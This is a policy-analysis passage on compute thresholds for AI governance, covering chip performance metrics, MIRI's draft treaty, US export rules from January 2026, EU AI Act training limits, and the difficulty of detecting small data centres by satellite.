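Rubin's TPP is more than twice as high in FP8 as in BF16, so a regulator who uses the higher figure overstates what Rubin can do for a developer who trains only in BF16.

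MIRI's treaty counts training compute differently. According to the definitions on If Anyone Builds It, inspectors would convert a run's operations to their 16-bit equivalent, count the operations actually performed, and use the higher number. The text does not explain the conversion. If it weights operations by bit length, the results are:

| Operations performed | 16-bit equivalent | Amount that counts |
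|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ in 32-bit | 2 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁴ in 16-bit | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁴ in 8-bit | 5 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁴ in 4-bit | 2.5 × 10²³ | 10²⁴ |

The treaty's training limit counts each operation equally, however short the numbers involved. At 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would reach its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in two years with 8-bit numbers and in four years with 16-bit numbers. The training limit therefore accounts for the extra speed of shorter formats, while the cluster limit, which adds up each chip's TPP, does so only partly.

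The choice of number format also affects limits set in plain operations per second. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked, required reports on clusters that exceeded 10²⁰ operations per second and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. It takes 25,000 Rubins in 16-bit, but only about 2,900 in 4-bit.

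MIRI's treaty treats servers with fast links as one cluster and sets the threshold at 25 gigabits per second in total. A single H100 typically connects to other servers at 16 times that speed, so an owner could not avoid the limit by spreading a normally networked cluster over several buildings.

### Capping the device as well as the quantity

In January 2026 the United States combined several kinds of limit when it relaxed its controls on chips for China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licence applications. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

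The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of roughly 20,800, 1% below the limit, which suggests that officials set the limit to include it. Nvidia's GB200 has a TPP of 40,000, far above the limit.

This cap sets a minimum number of devices for a given training run. A TPP of 21,000 allows at most about 1,310 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so training GPT-3 in 30 days at 40% utilisation would take at least 231 of the permitted chips, compared with 76 Rubins. The bandwidth condition covers chips that a TPP limit alone would miss, because a chip with modest arithmetic speed and very fast memory can still run models well.

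Limiting the performance of each device does little if a buyer can get more of them. IFP, a US think tank, points out that buyers can network chips to reach any total performance they want, which makes each chip's speed less important. The rule therefore also limits exports of each product to half of its US shipments, measured in total TPP since the product went on sale.

A limit set as a share of US sales can still allow a large amount. If US customers had bought a million H200s, exporters could send 500,000 to China and Macau, subject to the other conditions. Those chips would total 7.9 billion TPP, ten times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed one country from 2025 to 2027. But once US customers stop buying a chip in favor of newer ones, the limit on its exports stops rising.

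Two other conditions make the cap harder to avoid. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the bureau published the rule, so makers cannot design a new one to fit just under the limits, as Nvidia did with the H20 under earlier controls. An independent US laboratory must also test samples from each shipment to confirm their performance, memory and link speeds.

The same day, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they pass through the United States on their way abroad, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* reports that one category in the tariff covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 that also meet a bandwidth condition. The H200 falls near the middle of that range, so the category is in effect a description of that chip by its specifications.

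### Limits on total training compute

The best-known limit on total compute is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose a "systemic risk". Their developers have extra duties to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

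The threshold does not depend on which chips are used. 25,700 V100s, 3,200 H100s or 800 Rubins could reach it in 90 days at 40% utilisation. However, as the number of devices falls, more developers can afford a run of that size. Better algorithms, by contrast, make models below the threshold more capable without placing any new duties on their developers.

The threshold also does not cover what happens after training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the thresholds in existing laws and finds that none sets duties based on the compute used to run a model. Yet letting a model reason for longer can make it more capable. According to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run.

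### Do fixed thresholds age too quickly?

Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that a fixed compute limit is likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. None of the policies explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. As evidence that size is a poor guide, Hooker cites Meta's Llama-3 8B, which easily outperforms Falcon 180B, even though Falcon has more than 20 times as many parameters.

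That example compares parameters, while the laws count compute, and a small model can use a lot of compute if it trains on enough text. Comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b gives better evidence for Hooker's argument, because gpt-oss-20b performed much better with about the same compute.

Hooker also objects that the laws don't specify how to count FLOP, which leaves room for manipulation. The EU has since addressed part of this problem. Its count includes fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, and the Commission's guidelines explain how to estimate the total. But *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, says standard methods are still needed, especially for complex models.

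*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a US law journal, accepts that compute is an imprecise measure of risk but defends it as a first filter for identifying models that need testing. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins, but can test its capabilities only afterwards. These tests also lack common standards, and a developer could train a model to score low on them.

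The EU law works roughly this way. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that a developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as models above it. Both procedures reduce the harm from a badly chosen threshold, though the second works only if officials notice the model.

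The other reply to Hooker is to update the threshold. The Commission can do this through delegated acts, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends as a way to revise limits without a full vote of parliament. But critics disagree about whether the threshold should rise or fall. Hooker proposes a threshold that follows a percentile of the models released each year, combined with other measures of risk. Training compute for the largest models doubles about every six months. If compute for all models grew at that rate, such a threshold would rise from 10²⁵ to 6.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three years. A threshold meant to track a fixed level of capability would fall to 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP over the same period if algorithms became three times as efficient each year.

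Raising the threshold over time suits a regulator who wants to examine the newest models, whose abilities nobody knows yet, while lowering it suits one who wants to control a known danger, such as models that help people make biological weapons, no matter who trains them.

Some proposals adjust the threshold automatically. One is to state it in "effective compute", which corrects for better algorithms as economists correct prices for inflation. There is no agreed way to calculate it, and estimates of algorithmic progress differ too much to be useful here. After one year, a threshold of 10²⁵ would fall to 3.3 × 10²⁴ if algorithms became three times as efficient, and to 1.7 × 10²³ if they became 60 times as efficient.

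Another approach adds a cost condition. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the compute cost over $100 million. At $1.42 an hour and 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s costs almost exactly that. If a dollar buys 35% more computing each year, the same run would cost $74 million a year later and fall outside the bill. The condition protects small developers, but it raises the compute threshold in practice as computing gets cheaper, while better algorithms make smaller runs more capable.

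### The enforcement floor

A lowered limit keeps its meaning only if inspectors can still find the people who exceed it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that as the permitted amount of computing shrinks, finding hidden facilities would be the first part of enforcement to become impractical. Monitoring declared chips gets more expensive but still works. Tracking new chips also still works, because only a few companies make advanced chips and their memory.

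Satellite images can reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Facilities of that size need large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. The cooling units for 1,000 H100s resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all the smaller ones, though the test included only four.

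The table converts the cluster limits in three treaty proposals into numbers of devices, using 16-bit speeds. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits, including those proposed by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre.

| Proposal | Limit | H100s | Rubins |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, monitoring | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 4 |
| Miotti and colleagues, licence | 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 101 | 25 |
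| Aguirre, licence | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,010 | 250 |
| Miotti and colleagues, prohibition | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,100 | 2,500 |
| Aguirre, prohibition | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 101,000 | 25,000 |

Every limit at which monitoring or licensing begins is already too low for satellites to enforce. Intelligence agencies may do better than public research suggests, but owners may also hide their facilities. If they do, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out undetected sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

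The floor also rises as chips become more efficient, because satellites detect the effects of power use rather than computing speed. If speed per watt improves by 34% a year, a 10-megawatt site could have 24,000 H100-equivalents after three years. A limit that starts at 100,000 H100-equivalents and falls threefold a year would meet this rising floor after about 20 months, compared with about 25 months if the floor stayed at today's level.

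MIRI acknowledges that its limit of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". Its plan relies on other evidence, such as sales records, mandatory reports and interviews with technicians who build data centres. It suggests that governments could start with the largest sites and work down as their methods improve. As a precedent, it cites the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

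A limit that keeps falling will eventually apply to ordinary owners as well. The fastest consumer graphics cards are probably within a factor of ten of an H100. If a limit of 16 H100-equivalents fell threefold each year, it would reach a tenth of an H100 in 4.6 years, low enough to cover many gaming computers. Barnett expects limits on computing power to become unworkable if one consumer GPU can ever train a catastrophically dangerous model.

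The alternative is to slow the progress that makes lower limits necessary. *Article VIII* of MIRI's treaty would restrict research into more efficient training, faster AI chips, better chip manufacturing and training on consumer hardware. This would protect both the cluster limit and the training limit, but Barnett warns that governments would struggle to verify compliance. A country that bars inspectors from its military data centres might also bar them from its classified research.

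### The case for a stable count

A plain count of devices is the easiest limit to inspect because nobody has to agree on number formats, utilisation or the pace of algorithms. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* mentions two arms control precedents in its annotations. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each side 6,000 deployed nuclear warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The Washington Naval Treaty listed by name the ships that countries had to scrap.

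Leaving chip speed out of a limit makes only a modest difference for a few years. At 44% growth a year, the leading chips become three times as fast in three years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they contribute a factor of 27 in that time. A limit on the number of chips would then allow 81 times as much effective computation as it did at the start, and a limit on performance 27 times as much. Most of the increase comes from algorithms, which neither limit corrects for.

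A threefold error still matters when a limit is close to the level of danger, and an owner can get the whole gain at once by replacing old chips with new ones. Regulators could prevent this by counting only chips on a closed list of approved models, as the January 2026 rule partly does by excluding later products. If the limit also expired after two or three years, they would have to reconsider the number before better algorithms weakened it much further.
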